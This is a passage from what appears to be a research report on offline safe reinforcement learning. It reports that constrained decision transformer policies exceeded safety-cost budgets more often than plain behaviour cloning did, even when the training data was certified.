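The effect also depends on how strict the certificate is. When Haroon and Fleming allowed up to 40 per cent unsafe trajectories, more tasks received a certificate, but CDT stayed within the budget on only 14 of 24 selections, compared with 22 for plain cloning. CDT favours high-return behaviour, so it is more likely to imitate unsafe trajectories that earned high returns. On CarRun, one of three CDT policies exceeded the budget although only 5 per cent of its training trajectories were unsafe. Cloning the whole CarRun dataset gives almost no cost, so the violation must have come from how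 CDT learns. A certificate for the data cannot rule out such violations.
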